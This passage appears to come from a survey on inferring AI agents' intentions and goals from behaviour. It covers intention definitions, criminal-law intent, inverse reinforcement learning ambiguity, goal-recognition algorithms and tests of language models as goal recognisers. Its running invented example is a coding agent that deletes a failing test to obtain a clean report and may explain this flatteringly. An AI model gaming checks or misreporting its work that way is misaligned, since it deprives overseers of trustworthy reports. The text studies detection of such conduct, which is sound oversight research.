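To rule out luck, Ward and colleagues require that the agent's action make a difference to the outcome. If a test passes or fails at random, the agent may delete it in a run where it would have passed anyway. The agent did not intentionally cause the clean report in that run, because the report would have been clean whatever it did. An earlier definition, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, gets such cases wrong. For example, a video recommender might earn most when a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. Under the earlier definition, it intends people to watch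 only when they fall asleep, because that is its best possible outcome. Under the newer definition, it intends them to watch only when its recommendations make the difference.

The model is the agent's own picture of the world, which may be wrong. In a standard philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. The agent in the invented trace never opened the test file. If the test checked a discount rule that was still in use, and nothing in the agent's picture of the project connected the file with that rule, the agent removed a working safeguard without intending to.

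### From beliefs to behaviour

An observer cannot read the utilities in the table from a trace, and an agent's model of the world is hardly easier to inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that uses only behaviour. They represent the agent as a mapping from every possible change in its environment to the policy it would then adopt. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed whatever it does, subject to the same smallest-set conditions.

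They prove that the two definitions agree under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility under every change to its environment. It must also prefer one policy to another only when the first is strictly better.

To prove this, first suppose the agent abandons π for π′ once the outcome is secure, although it never intended the outcome in the subjective sense. Then π would still be strictly better than π′ in the changed environment, so an optimal agent would not have switched. Conversely, suppose the agent did intend the outcome. With the outcome secure, π′ is at least as good as π. If π′ is better, an optimal agent switches. If the two are equally good, the tie rule makes the agent switch.

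For the deleted test, an observer could make the test software skip the test and see whether the agent still removes the file. A single trace cannot provide this comparison because it records what the agent did in one set of circumstances, while the definition concerns what it would do in others. Resampling, which means restarting a model many times from a chosen point in its trace, is one way to get closer to the comparison. The change must also affect nothing else. For example, a skip marker may suggest to the agent that the developers have given up on the test, which would give an agent inclined to tidy up a new reason to delete it.

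Without robust optimality, the behavioural definition can ascribe intentions that a system lacks or miss ones that it has. A thermostat stops heating if something else warms the room, so it would count as intending a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, and think it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. An agent that learned in training to delete failing tests might keep doing so out of something like habit, even when the report was certain to be clean anyway. Under the behavioural definition, it would then not intend to get a clean report, although training reinforced the habit because it produced clean reports.

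### A game-playing agent and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural definition to CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player passes obstacles and enemies to collect a coin, normally at the far right of the level. Other researchers had found that agents trained on this version learn to run to the right-hand end and ignore coins elsewhere. When the experimenters put a coin directly in front of such an agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its policy. Agents trained on levels with coins in many places did change their route, so the definition counts getting the coin as something they intended. Applying the definition fully would require checking every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which the researchers call infeasible in practice.

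The researchers then tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin, and the model tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, the model recommends the aspirin. Since the advice changed once help was certain, they take this as evidence that the model intended to make the user seek help.

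In another example, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and it answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. It dropped the hints if the user had already said "banana", but kept hinting if the user had said "apple". The "apple" control makes it less likely that GPT-4 was responding to any mention of fruit. When the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered towards "monkey" and changed its approach once the user had said it, as one would expect if it intended the intermediate step as a means.

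These are individual exchanges chosen as demonstrations, and they don't show how often the model would respond the same way. The researchers also had to assume that a reply with a different meaning reflects a different policy. Their last example shows how an apparently simple intervention can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that the model translated the text to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once he said he already knew how.

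Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. Because the added sentence both secured the outcome and named the explosive, a third version of the prompt that named C-4 without claiming any knowledge of it would have helped to separate the two effects.

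### What criminal law counts as intended

Courts have long distinguished what people aim at from what they merely foresee. Hal Ashton drew on criminal law to develop definitions of intent that would suit algorithms, and Ward and colleagues use his requirements to check their own definition. The table applies his kinds of intent to the deleted test.

| Kind of intent | When it applies | In the deleted test |
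|---|---|---|
| Direct | The result is the actor's aim | The agent deletes the file to get a clean report |
| Means to an end | The result is a necessary step towards an aim | It removes the file because a clean report requires it |
| Oblique | The result is a side effect that the actor knows to be virtually certain | It deletes the file to tidy up, knowing that the report will be clean |
| Ulterior | The actor is committed to acting later, if some condition arises, to bring about the result | Early in the run, it commits itself to deleting any test that it cannot get to pass |

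A person can directly intend a result without enjoying it or being likely to achieve it. A patient can intend to have a tooth out without wanting the pain, and an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. The law also treats the means a person chooses as intended, just like the aim. In a 1960 English case, the court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

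Oblique intent covers someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths don't help the bomber collect the money, but the bomber knows that they are virtually certain if the bomb goes off, and this knowledge can be enough for murder. A surgeon who attempts a desperate operation also knows that the patient will almost certainly die, but does not obliquely intend the death, because the operation is an attempt to prevent it.

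Of the four, direct intent and its extension to means distinguish a purpose from a foreseen side effect. Oblique intent is designed to treat the two similarly. If the agent knew that deleting the test would clear the failure, it intended the clean report at least obliquely, even if it deleted the test only to tidy up. That may matter to somebody deciding whether the agent's operator took enough care, but a developer can't learn from it why the agent deleted the test. The definition proposed by Ward and colleagues covers only direct intent.

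Ulterior intent matters for agents because their policies are largely conditional. An agent may already be committed, before any test has failed, to deleting tests it can't get to pass, and a run in which every test passes would not reveal this.

An observer can also test for an aim by making the result impossible, instead of guaranteeing it, and seeing whether the agent acts differently. In the deleted-test case, a protected copy of the test could run from another folder, so deleting the file would not remove the failure. If an agent knew this and deleted the file anyway, a clean report was probably not its only reason. But this method can miss an aim when the agent has several. The third agent in the table of utilities also wanted a clean report, but it would still delete the file for tidiness, at a net gain of 0.5.

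Some offences are defined almost entirely by purpose. Under US law, spoofing a market means placing a bid or offer with the intention of cancelling it before anyone accepts. How often a trading program cancels its orders therefore cannot establish whether it is spoofing. A program that cancels nearly all its orders might have intended each one to go through and cancelled only as prices moved. Another might cancel no more often than its competitors but still be spoofing, because it intended from the start to cancel whenever certain conditions arose.

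### When goals and errors trade places

The agreement between subjective and behavioural intention depends on the agent choosing well. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's reward function from its actions, have studied what happens without that assumption. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, noticed that it has a trivial solution. If every action earns zero reward, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Early methods avoided this by looking for a reward under which the observed policy outperforms all others by the widest margin. Other ambiguities are harmless or can be resolved. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the agent's preferences, and an observer can distinguish between some candidate reward functions by watching an optimal agent in enough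 different environments.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identified a worse ambiguity, one that more observation does not necessarily resolve. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's competence and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

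Take an agent with two possible actions, keeping a failing test or deleting it, and suppose that it always deletes. Three of the planner and reward pairs that fit this behaviour are:

| Planner | Reward for keeping | Reward for deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | 0 | −1 |

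The agent in the first row wants nothing. In the second row, it wants to delete the test and is competent at doing so. In the third, it wants to avoid deleting tests but is as bad as possible at achieving what it wants. All three always do the same thing. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching the agent for longer cannot help.

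Less contrived pairs of agents create the same difficulty. Suppose one agent wants to remove failing tests and does so without error, while a second wants to remove only obsolete tests but mistakes every failing test it cannot fix for an obsolete one. The two delete the same files everywhere, and the behavioural test for intention does not distinguish them. If the test software skips a failing test, neither agent sees a failure and both leave the file alone, so both count as having acted for a clean report. That conclusion is wrong for the second agent. The inference depends on the assumption that an agent is robustly optimal for its own goal, and the second agent is not.

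When several explanations fit equally well, the usual practice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here if an explanation's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any planner and reward, a short program can compute the agent's behaviour, and a few more lines can turn that behaviour into one of the three pairs in the table. The contrived pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest explanation. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes very little code, so simplicity cannot be used even to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

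They also argue that a believable account of an agent is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to specify how the agent errs. For people, that would include why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture that they support with examples but have not proved. The results they do prove assume a programming language in which operations such as "pick the largest" are short.

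People still judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and call these "normative assumptions" because observation alone cannot supply them. Such assumptions may work less well for AI agents, given the doubts Smith and colleagues raised about language models' goals. Goal-recognition algorithms avoid the problem by starting from a list of candidate goals and fixed assumptions about how an agent would pursue each.

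### Predicting what the agent will do elsewhere

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do in new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far past behaviour narrows the possibilities. They assume that the agent acts as though it had a causal model of the world and chooses whatever that model predicts will give the highest expected utility. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. Finally, they assume that the observer sees the resulting utility and has seen the agent try every available decision.

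The main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty per cent of patients have a certain blood-pressure reading. Treatment A helps all of these patients, and B helps half of them. The system's operators want to use it for people who take a second drug that gives everyone this reading. The system might believe that A is not the best treatment for these people, even though it seems the obvious choice.

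The record still applies to the 40% of patients who would have had the reading anyway. Nobody has seen how either treatment works in the other 60% once the second drug has changed their reading, so the system's model could imply anything about them. If it implies that B would help all of them and A none, then A helps 40% of all patients and B helps 80%, a gap (A minus B) of −0.4. If it implies the reverse, A helps everyone and B only 20%, a gap of +0.8. Since the gap can be negative or positive, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

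Bellot and colleagues prove that, in general, when the change consists of fixing some variables at known values, an observer can rule out an action if and only if some alternative beats it under every causal model that fits the data. Ruling out an action is easier when the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. If 90% of patients had already had the reading, with the same success rates, the worst possible gap for A would be +0.35, and the observer could be sure that the system would not choose B. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the range of possible gaps. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, no amount of data from the old environment rules out any action.

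The agent's beliefs about its own conduct may be even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues consider whether a system believes that its decision is fair, meaning that the result would have been equally good had the person belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible with this belief, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the system "intends" to be unfair.

Relaxing the assumptions widens the bounds. Suppose the medical system pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured one at least 90% of the time when the measurement is good. The guaranteed minimum for A then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, the minimum falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can learn nothing from the behaviour about the choice between treatments.

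Someone trying to establish the purpose of an action often doesn't know the agent's real utility, because that is what they want to find out. They can still use theory to work out what would follow if they knew more. If they have grounds to think that the agent pursues its goals competently, they can infer which outcomes it acts for from how it responds to changed circumstances. If they know its goals and where its model of the world is accurate, they can rule out some of its future actions. The grounds for such premises have to come from outside the behaviour, for example from what developers rewarded in training.

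### Whether there is a goal at all

All of this assumes that the agent has goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) proposes a way to measure how far that is true, based on Dennett's intentional stance. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts by predicting a system's behaviour on the assumption that it pursues a particular utility function with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much more accurate this prediction is, at the level of competence that best fits the behaviour, than one that treats every action as equally likely.

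In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction also gives it an 80% chance of doing so. The calculation uses natural logarithms:

```
goal-based prediction:  0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2  =  −0.50
random prediction:      log 0.5                    =  −0.69
goal-directedness:      −0.50 − (−0.69)            =   0.19
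```

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the measure reflects only that the result is unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. Any system also scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect.

The experiments used a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. Scores fell as MacDermott and colleagues made the agent's moves more random. They also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that an agent is trying to achieve it. But when the algorithm could search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high despite the larger goal area. The agent always headed for the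 nearest goal squares, so it behaved like an agent whose goal was to reach those squares in particular.

An analyst using the measure must choose which variables might be the target, and a poor choice can make the result meaningless. Any agent without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model against the text it produces reveals little. If the analyst leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. The analyst must also be able to run other policies in the same environment. Finally, the measure can give very different scores to two nearly identical agents if one early difference takes them into different situations.

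It can also fail to separate means from ends. If an agent's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. Suppose the deletion affects whether the user accepts the work only through the test report. An agent that cared only about acceptance would then seem at least as strongly directed at the report as at acceptance.

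*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) takes a less mathematical approach. It proposes a way for regulators and developers to rate how far a system functions like an intentional actor, without making any claim about consciousness. Evaluators would score the system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions without a prompt), temporal commitment (keeping to a plan through interruptions) and coherence (fitting means to ends). The last two criteria show Bratman's influence. The average score places the system on one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer supervision.

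The only application so far is to a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant, whose score of about 3.0 puts it on the second-highest level. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as an unvalidated proposal with provisional thresholds and unknown agreement between human raters, and they warn that systems might behave differently under evaluation. Because the test weights its criteria equally, a system with 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and land on the same level as the contract assistant, despite having no stable objective. The test also rates whole systems, so two coding agents could receive identical scores even if one deletes tests to tidy a project and the other deletes them to hide its failures.

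## Tests of algorithms that infer a goal from a sequence of actions

Computer scientists have long worked on a simplified version of the problem that the deleted test poses. They list the possible goals in advance, specify what every action does, and write a program to work out which goal an agent is pursuing. Since they choose the agent's goal, they can count how often the program gets it right.

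### The goal-recognition problem

A goal-recognition problem consists of a description of the possible actions, a starting state, a list of candidate goals and a sequence of observed actions. The description covers what each action requires and changes. A goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. The observed actions are in the right order, but any number of actions may be missing from any point in the sequence. The algorithm has to rank the candidate goals or give each one a probability.

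*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses the example of an agent that stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The agent takes block D off B and puts it down, moves E from A onto D, then picks up R and puts it on top. The full sequence shows that the word is RED, but an observer who sees only E moving onto D can't tell RED from BED.

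In the deleted-test example, the starting state would be a project with two failing tests, and the observed actions would be the steps of the trace. The candidate goals might be fixing the bug, getting the tests to pass by any means, and tidying the project.

### Comparing the cost of each goal with and without the actions

Most early programs compared an agent's actions with a hand-written library of plans. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for an optimal sequence of actions leading to a goal. In their first version, from 2009, a goal remained a candidate only if one of its optimal plans contained the observed actions, so a single detour could rule out the agent's real goal.

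Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), solved this by running the planner twice for each candidate goal. The first run finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions in order, and the second finds the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between the two costs determines how likely the actions would be if the agent had that goal, and Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with the goal's prior probability:

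```
D(G)                 =  cost of reaching G with the observed actions
                        − cost of reaching G without them
P(actions | G)       =  1 / (1 + exp(β D(G)))
P(G | actions)       is proportional to  P(actions | G) × P(G)
```

The constant β sets how strongly the agent is assumed to prefer lower-cost plans. In the paper's main example, an agent starts at the bottom of a grid and takes an inefficient route towards one of six goals, A to F. Straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2. After six moves, a plan to reach A costs 11.2 if it includes the observed moves and 8.1 if it does not, a difference of 3.2. For C, the difference is only 0.8. With β set to 1, the likelihood of the moves is about 0.04 if the goal is A and 0.30 if it is C, so C is more than seven times as probable as A if both have the same prior.

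The agent was heading for E. The method favoured A, B and C after three moves, then C and D, and E alone after eleven. The 2009 version would have rejected all six goals because the agent's path did not fit an optimal route to any of them.

Calculating the cost without the observed actions shows how well a goal predicts them. Suppose an agent that can only move up, down, left or right begins by going up, and three goals lie above it, one straight ahead and two off to the sides. Going up is consistent with an efficient route to any of them. But an agent heading for a side goal could have started sideways without losing time, whereas one heading straight up could not. The first move is therefore better evidence for the goal straight ahead.

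Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains with between 2 and 20 candidate goals, giving every goal the same prior. With an optimal planner, the true goal was among the top-ranked candidates in every problem once at least half the actions were visible. When only 10% were visible, the block-stacking problems averaged six goals tied for first. Those problems also took the optimal planner between 20 and 35 minutes each. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found needed less than a minute, but it missed the true goal in about a quarter of the block-stacking problems even when every action was visible. The method depends on good estimates of plan cost, and nobody has a reliable figure for the relative plan costs of a coding agent repairing a discount calculation and deleting a file.

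### Counting steps that every route must include

A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point, or an action that the agent must take, on every route to a goal. For R to end up on E, for example, the agent must at some point be holding R while nothing is on top of E. Pereira and colleagues extract the landmarks of each candidate goal once, in advance. For each goal, they then count the landmarks that were true at the start or were achieved by the observed actions, plus any that must have been achieved earlier even though nobody saw them. They rank the goals by the share of landmarks achieved, highest first.

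After an observer has seen E come off A and go onto D, 6 of RED's 10 landmarks have been achieved, compared with 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD. These shares are not probabilities, and the ranking depends partly on the scoring rule. A second rule by Pereira and colleagues averages progress over the separate parts of each goal. It gives RED 0.66, SAD 0.58 and BED 0.54, which puts SAD ahead of BED. A third rule gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share.

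If the observer sees every action without error, the averaging rule provably never ranks a wrong goal above the true one, though the two can tie. The proof excludes lists in which one goal is part of another. In those lists, the smaller goal looks more likely until the agent has achieved it and kept going. In the deleted-test example, "all tests pass" is part of "the discount is correct and all tests pass", so an honest repair could look for most of its length like an attempt only to get the tests to pass.

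A program that infers goals by counting landmarks can also attribute an action to the wrong purpose. Suppose test_legacy_discount.py is the only leftover file in a project. The agent can't tidy the project without deleting it, so the deletion is a landmark for tidying. But the deletion is not a landmark for a clean test report, because the agent could have edited the test or set the test software to skip it. The program would then treat the deletion as evidence of tidying only, although it serves both goals.

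### Inverse planning

Inverse planning means asking which goals, and sometimes which beliefs, would make the observed actions sensible choices. Cognitive scientists also use it to model how people interpret moving figures. It usually assumes an agent that is rational but noisy, which tends to choose good actions and sometimes chooses worse ones. The standard formula is a Boltzmann distribution, borrowed from physics:

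```
P(a | s, g)  =  exp(−β C(s, a, g))  /  sum over all actions a′ of exp(−β C(s, a′, g))
```

Here C(s, a, g) is the lowest cost of reaching goal g from state s if the agent starts with action a. Suppose two actions are available, and the best routes that begin with them have costs of 2 and 3. With β at 0, the agent picks each action half the time. With β at 1, it picks the lower-cost action 73% of the time, and with β at 3, 95% of the time. To infer the goal, an observer multiplies each goal's prior probability by the probability of each observed action given that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

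The agent may act on false beliefs, which an observer can try to infer together with its goal. *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind Setting*, by Persiani and Hellström, gives the example of a computer system that runs a building and has information that a certain door is closed. If someone walks towards the door without fetching the key, the system can infer that the person believes the door is open. Their method scores each combination of goal and belief by how efficient the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal and belief. The shortest plan scores 1, and a plan two steps longer scores exp(−2), or about 0.14. Similarly, deleting the test is a reasonable step towards a correct discount if the agent believes that the shop has dropped the rule that the test checks.

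A program can calculate these costs for blocks and grids because somebody has specified every action. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) instead uses a language model, which predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal and then compares these predictions with what the person did. The same approach could work for software traces, but the accuracy of the likelihoods would depend on how accurately the model represents coding agents' behaviour.

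### The deleted test in numbers

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the calculation works. In this example, most agents with this task are trying to fix the bug, but those that are seldom delete tests.

| | Fixing the bug | Passing by any means | Tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of the deletion | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
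| Probability after the deletion | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Likelihood of an open report | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the report | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The products in the third row add up to 0.029, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the fourth. The goal of passing by any means was initially 18 times less probable than fixing the bug, but the deletion is 30 times more likely under that goal, which makes it the most probable. If the agent openly states in its final report that it deleted the file, fixing the bug becomes the most probable goal again, because an agent that wanted to hide a failure would be less likely to say so.

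The total of 0.029 is also a prediction that 2.9% of such runs include a deletion, which an observer could check. In *Merged, Not Measured*, only 0.6% of the performance fixes that touched tests removed any. Those fixes were a different kind of task, but if the true rate here were equally low, the invented likelihoods would be about five times too high overall. Dividing all three by five would not change the conclusion, because the probabilities depend only on the ratios between the likelihoods.

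The priors strongly affect the result. If the goal of passing by any means had a prior of 0.30 instead of 0.05, and fixing the bug had a prior of 0.65, the deletion would raise the probability of the first goal to 0.89. Results from Zhong and colleagues indicate that how often a model cheats can depend heavily on its instructions, so using a single prior for a model makes little sense.

The last step of the calculation also assumes that, for any given goal, deleting the test does not affect how likely the agent is to report it. This may be wrong, because an agent that wants its work accepted and expects the user to notice the missing file has a reason to mention the deletion, perhaps with a flattering explanation. In that case 0.2 is too low, and the report is weaker evidence of the agent's honesty than the table suggests.

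### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model can attempt goal recognition without a planner, working from a description of the problem in a prompt. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested four models this way in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (May 2026). "Zero-shot" means the models received no worked examples or training for the task. Each model had to score every candidate goal, with the scores adding up to 1, name the goal or goals with the highest score, and then explain its reasoning. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those named.

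The problems came from four standard domains. Blocks World had about 20 candidate goals per problem. Campus, a simple domain with short plans, had two. Driverlog, which involves drivers, trucks and packages, had about seven, as did Dock-Worker Robots, where complete plans averaged 52 actions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over all four domains, with the landmark method for comparison.

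| Actions visible | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 85.6 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download, did better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time. It also seems to beat the landmark method when few actions are visible, but mainly because it named more goals. With 10% of actions visible, it named an average of 4.9 goals per problem, against 1.3 for the landmark method. Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report precision, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals named. With 10% of actions visible, the landmark method's precision was 39% and GPT-OSS's was 28%. With all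 actions visible, GPT-OSS led by 94% to 89%.

The number of goals named also explains some of the stranger results. With 10% of the actions visible, GPT-4o was correct on every Campus problem, but it hardly chose between the two candidate goals, naming an average of 1.9 of them. On the dock-robot problems, it saw complete plans, named 1.9 of about 7.3 goals and was correct 25% of the time, about as often as if it had picked that many at random. GPT-5.4 appears to get worse between 10% and 30% because it named fewer goals per problem, 2.0 instead of 4.6, but its precision rose.

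Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on general knowledge of the domains and failed to take in new evidence. This is largely fair, although GPT-4o named less than half as many goals when shown all the actions as when shown 10% of them, and still found the true goal about as often. The models may also have differed in how much they reasoned before answering. With complete plans, GPT-OSS generated about 7,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with about 1,100 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The required format put the scores before the explanation, so much of GPT-OSS's extra text was probably reasoning that preceded the scores.

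*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared the beliefs of language models with exact Bayesian calculations as experimental results came in. Without reasoning, the models soon drifted away from the correct probabilities. They ended up giving the true hypothesis a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian experimenter would have reached. But long outputs do not guarantee good answers, since Qwen generated about 18,000 tokens per problem with complete plans and often returned nothing usable.

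The models were not told in the prompt that actions could be missing, which may have made the task harder than intended. When actions are missing, a block can seem to move while another block is still on top of it. GPT-OSS sometimes worked around such contradictions, but in one case it gave every goal the same score because the sequence looked impossible. Qwen sometimes declared the sequence impossible and stopped.

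The models' explanations were not a reliable guide to their scores either. GPT-4o justified one answer by claiming that no candidate goal mentioned a particular block, when several did. It also tended to favour the first goal on the list, so developers who use a language model to label traces would benefit from shuffling the candidate purposes and checking whether the labels change.

Models do worse when they have to name a goal in full. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes tests in which a robot knows only part of what a person wants, and a language model has to identify the whole goal. With the better of two prompts, Google's Gemma was completely correct in 22% of cases and Qwen in 52%. Qwen still found 75% of the hidden parts in one domain, so it was often nearly right. But a nearly correct answer about an agent's goal may leave out the part that matters to an observer, such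 as an aim to avoid review.

### When the observed agent is a language model

The observed actions in all these tests came from a planner or a person. Tests on language-model agents have mostly measured something easier than inferring purpose.

The largest of these tests uses network traffic. For *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 runs in which language-model agents carried out 20 tasks, such as answering questions, writing code or attacking a deliberately vulnerable website. To find out how much an organisation could learn about an agent without reading its encrypted messages, they tested 13 methods that used only features such as the size, direction and timing of data packets.

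Of the 209 test runs, 189 were harmless, so a program that called every run harmless would have been 90.4% accurate. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate at distinguishing malicious runs from harmless ones, but seven of them missed more than half of the 20 malicious runs. One of those seven, AWF, was 90.4% accurate and detected only three. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, detected 17 and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless runs. When the task was to identify which of five kinds of work an agent was doing, the best method was correct 72.7% of the time.

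Li and colleagues divided the runs at random within each task, so the methods had already been given other runs of every task on which they were tested. The results do not show whether the methods would recognise a new kind of attack. The agents were carrying out assigned tasks, so "malicious" describes the assignment. Detecting a harmful step that an agent chose for itself during ordinary work would be a different and probably harder problem.

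Agents can also be identified from their traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a system, AgentPrint, that recognises which agent produced a recording with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.866. But knowing which coding agent a developer is running does little to explain why it deleted a file.

*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) comes closer to inverse planning. It applies Bayesian inference to the tool calls of language-model agents to work out which steps must come before others, such as creating a network before putting a server on it. This could help an observer separate necessary steps from optional ones, but it does not identify the goal. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) tries to infer the intentions of language-model agents, but from what they say to one another.

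People therefore still do much of the work of interpreting actions. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural testing of AI systems, describes human interpretation of action sequences as useful but slow, subjective and hard to scale, and calls for automated methods.

### Where the assumptions fail

Goal recognisers usually assume that the true goal is on their list of candidates. If it is not, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the goals that are. Suppose the project had a standing instruction, unknown to the observer, to remove anything marked "legacy". If the goal of following it had a prior of 0.05, subtracted from the prior for fixing the bug, and a 0.9 likelihood of leading to the deletion, it would be the most probable explanation, at 0.61. An observer who left it off the list would conclude that the agent most likely wanted to pass by any means, and nothing in the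 calculation would reveal the omission.

Observers can also list only goals they have concepts for. Persiani and Hellström point out that observers could interpret the same walk down a hallway as an attempt to reach a place or a person, depending on which model they use.

Goals are also harder to infer when some steps are irrational or irrelevant. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a cook who picks up and chops an onion, picks up a plate, and then continues making soup. A recogniser that requires every action to serve the goal would rule out soup because of the plate. Recognisers usually avoid this error by allowing for some random behaviour. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* does so by modelling each step as a rational choice mixed with a small chance of picking any remaining step.

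This prevents the true goal from being ruled out, but it also weakens the evidence from deliberate actions. If one action in five in the invented calculation is a random pick from ten possibilities, the likelihoods of the deletion become 0.028, 0.26 and 0.10. The probability, after the deletion, that the agent's goal is to fix the bug then rises from 0.31 to 0.58. Whether the deletion looks suspicious therefore depends on how error-prone the observer thinks the agent is, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that the observer cannot determine the agent's error rate from behaviour alone.

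This assumption is particularly uncertain for language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most did not fully use their abilities to pursue a goal they had been given. An observer might then mistake a lack of effort for a different goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions for identifying a goal from behavioural experiments: the observer sees everything and can design new environments, and the agent maximises a utility function and generalises perfectly. It describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents based on language models.

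Goals can also change during a run. *PIRA-Bench* (2026), which concerns people using apps, treats a realistic record as several interleaved tasks mixed with idle scrolling and other noise. A coding agent might start by trying to fix the bug and, after the second failed test run, aim only to produce a clean report. A method that assumes one goal for the whole trace would then count the honest work in the first five steps as evidence against the correct explanation of the sixth. An agent can also choose actions that fit several candidate goals equally well, which leaves the observer's probabilities almost unchanged.

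### From benchmarks to open-ended agents

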